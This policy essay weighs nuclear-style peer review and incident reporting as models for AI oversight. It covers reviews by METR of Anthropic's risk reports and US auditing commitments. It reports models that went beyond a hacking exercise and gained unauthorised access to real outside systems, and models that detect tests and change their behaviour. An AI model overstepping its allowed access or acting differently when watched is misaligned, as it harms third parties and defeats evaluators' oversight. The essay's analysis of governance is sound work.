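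France convened a Security Council debate on AI on 23 September 2026. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the situation to the dawn of the atomic age, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to agree on common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made requests closer to the nuclear safety regime: international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share what had gone wrong, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

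Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, opposed constraining AI with any new global governance structure. He had taken the same position at the UN a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models.

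The United States also opposed binding standards for reactors in 1993 and the Swiss amendment in 2014, but accepted a weaker alternative both times. Voluntary review may therefore be the most it would accept for AI. Even that could fail if it required a new organisation, since Kratsios objected to new structures as well as binding rules.

### What the nuclear instruments would look like for AI

Most of the nuclear instruments have at least a partial AI counterpart, but none of these covers the same ground.

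| Nuclear instrument | AI counterpart | Nearest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early notification convention | Governments warn one another of serious AI incidents | No treaty known; EU and Californian laws require developers to report to authorities |
| INES | A common severity scale | OECD definitions that separate incidents, serious incidents and disasters |
| National reports and questions | Governments explain how they oversee AI and answer one another's questions | Periodic reports under the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which deals with human rights |
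| IRRS missions | Foreign experts review a country's AI regulator | None known; UNESCO has a method for assessing a country's readiness |
| WANO reviews | AI companies review one another | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |

Two disclosures in 2026 show how incident reporting works without a treaty. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on its own test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The institute had given the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. Britain chose to be fairly open about an embarrassing event,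 but another government might have kept quiet.

The other disclosure came from Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, all during tests that a contractor had connected to the internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 records. It found the fourth, which had happened in January, only in August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

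In 1986 Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl without relying on Soviet disclosure. An AI incident leaves no fallout for other countries to detect, and the best evidence is usually in the developer's own records. A victim may notice a break-in but not know that an AI model was responsible. A duty to notify would therefore matter more for AI than for reactors, and would be harder to check.

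A severity scale would help to sort reports of AI incidents. The World Internet Conference, using OECD data, counted about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD gathers these largely from news coverage, so some of the increase may reflect press attention, and the totals don't measure severity. But AI has no common unit for comparing a stolen password, a false arrest and a power cut, whereas INES can measure large releases in terabecquerels. The easiest part of INES to copy is probably its third criterion, which rates failures of protection that harmed nobody.

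Reviews between governments have made less progress. National AI safety institutes, including those of Britain, Japan and the United States, have worked together on testing companies' models. They do not review one another's independence, staffing or powers, as an IRRS team does for a nuclear regulator.

The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic also covered less than a WANO review. Each company ran its own tests on the other's models and published the results, but neither sent staff to see how the other worked. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so this was outside review rather than peer review.

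### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its latest *Risk Report* (2026). The company argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. METR gave its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

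Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had read only the internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers can learn that the missing material is unfavourable but can't see it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

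METR's review compares well with the 2007 IAEA mission to Japan. Both teams relied heavily on the host's account of itself, but METR's reviewers said plainly that the account was inadequate. They also published within about two months of the report. METR had been similarly blunt in May about Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

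Access then improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Under the new terms, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

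Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. WANO doesn't give outsiders even that much information. But readers still have to trust that METR weighed the evidence correctly.

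### The auditors agreed with the White House

Outside review is also becoming a political commitment in the United States. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitment is voluntary and follows an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

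Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The IAEA normally sets standards before it conducts reviews. The gap may do little harm if the auditors start slowly. It would matter more if companies chose auditors whose methods suited them and the standards were then written to fit those methods.

### Do the conditions for peer review hold?

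AI companies have less reason than American nuclear utilities to feel like hostages of one another. If a chatbot embarrasses its maker, customers can switch to a competitor within minutes, so a small accident may even help the other companies. But no company would gain from a catastrophe, and Amodei told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. The utilities learned from Three Mile Island what they stood to lose, whereas AI developers would have to act on a forecast.

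Technical standards for AI are also much less settled. An OSART team can compare a plant with published IAEA requirements, whereas Anthropic sets its own risk thresholds, and its August report includes changes to the one for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A group of governments would find it even harder than a company and its reviewer to agree on whether a threshold has been crossed.

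A deeper problem, according to Rost, is that recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour. Even full access to a model's internal data doesn't solve this. Control room crews also behave better when someone is watching, but a former shift manager has a good idea of what they do the rest of the time. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, so the nuclear method of sending experienced colleagues to watch would work less well for AI.

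Competition makes exchanges between companies riskier. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they could share methods without losing customers. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

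The suit is about slowing down, and a court could easily treat companies' reviews of one another's safety differently. But the suit could still make company lawyers cautious about any meeting between competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question that November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A neutral reviewer such as METR avoids part of the problem, because competitors don't have to see one another's secrets.

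Peer review also needs a regulator that can act when a company ignores its reviewers. Managers at Peach Bottom resisted INPO until the NRC shut the plant. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models under its AI Act, but the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has no federal body that licenses models or can order them withdrawn on safety grounds. Several papers in Hatz's review call for a single national overseer with a clear mandate. Some would also require developers to show in advance that their risks are below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Without such a body, an American company that rejects a finding risks bad publicity and may break a promise to the White House.

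The timetable is the part of the nuclear model that fits AI worst. A three-year review cycle is tolerable for reactors, which change slowly over decades, but an AI company can release several generations of models in that time. Even METR's October review covered models from July, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. The Stimson Center made the same complaint about the Security Council, saying that technology changes faster than diplomats can agree.

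Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer have evaluators who stay inside the company, which would largely solve the timing problem. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The NRC's resident inspectors are another, although they work for a regulator and a plant's owner can't make them leave.

### A first step or false assurance

The main argument for soft review is that governments and companies might accept it. Nearly every country with reactors joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, partly because it threatened none of them. AI also has fewer important participants. Belfield expects that international rules could focus on the 5–10 largest companies. In a group that small, a refusal to take part would be obvious, as it would have been among the 17 countries in the European stress tests.

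Outside review in AI has already had some small effects without a law or treaty. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing records for METR, much as Britain found weaknesses in its fire analysis while preparing for a European review. METR also expected its criticism in May to lead to changes in the public version of Anthropic's February report.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that embedding METR would give the appearance of oversight without the substance. Gyges writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The new access terms, which came out a month after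 the article, address some of the complaint about secrecy but not the one about independence.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that the ties have not made METR timid, but weaker evidence that the two don't share blind spots. Reviewers who train, work and socialise with AI developers could come to share a mistaken belief with them, as Japan's nuclear regulators did with operators, even if neither group is trying to please the other.

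An accurate review can also give false assurance once it is out of date. METR's October conclusion depended mainly on what Anthropic's models could not do, and each new release can do more. A minister who remembers only that an outside expert called the risk low could still be relying on that judgment a year later. In Japan, the 2007 finding that NISA was "effectively independent" stayed on the record until the Fukushima accident.

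Companies could reduce this danger by putting an expiry date on each verdict and giving the unredacted review to a government regulator. INPO did something similar when it reported serious problems to the NRC. This would keep secrets from competitors while letting someone with legal authority see the evidence. The United States would first have to create that regulator for AI, and opponents could cite a favourable review as a reason not to.
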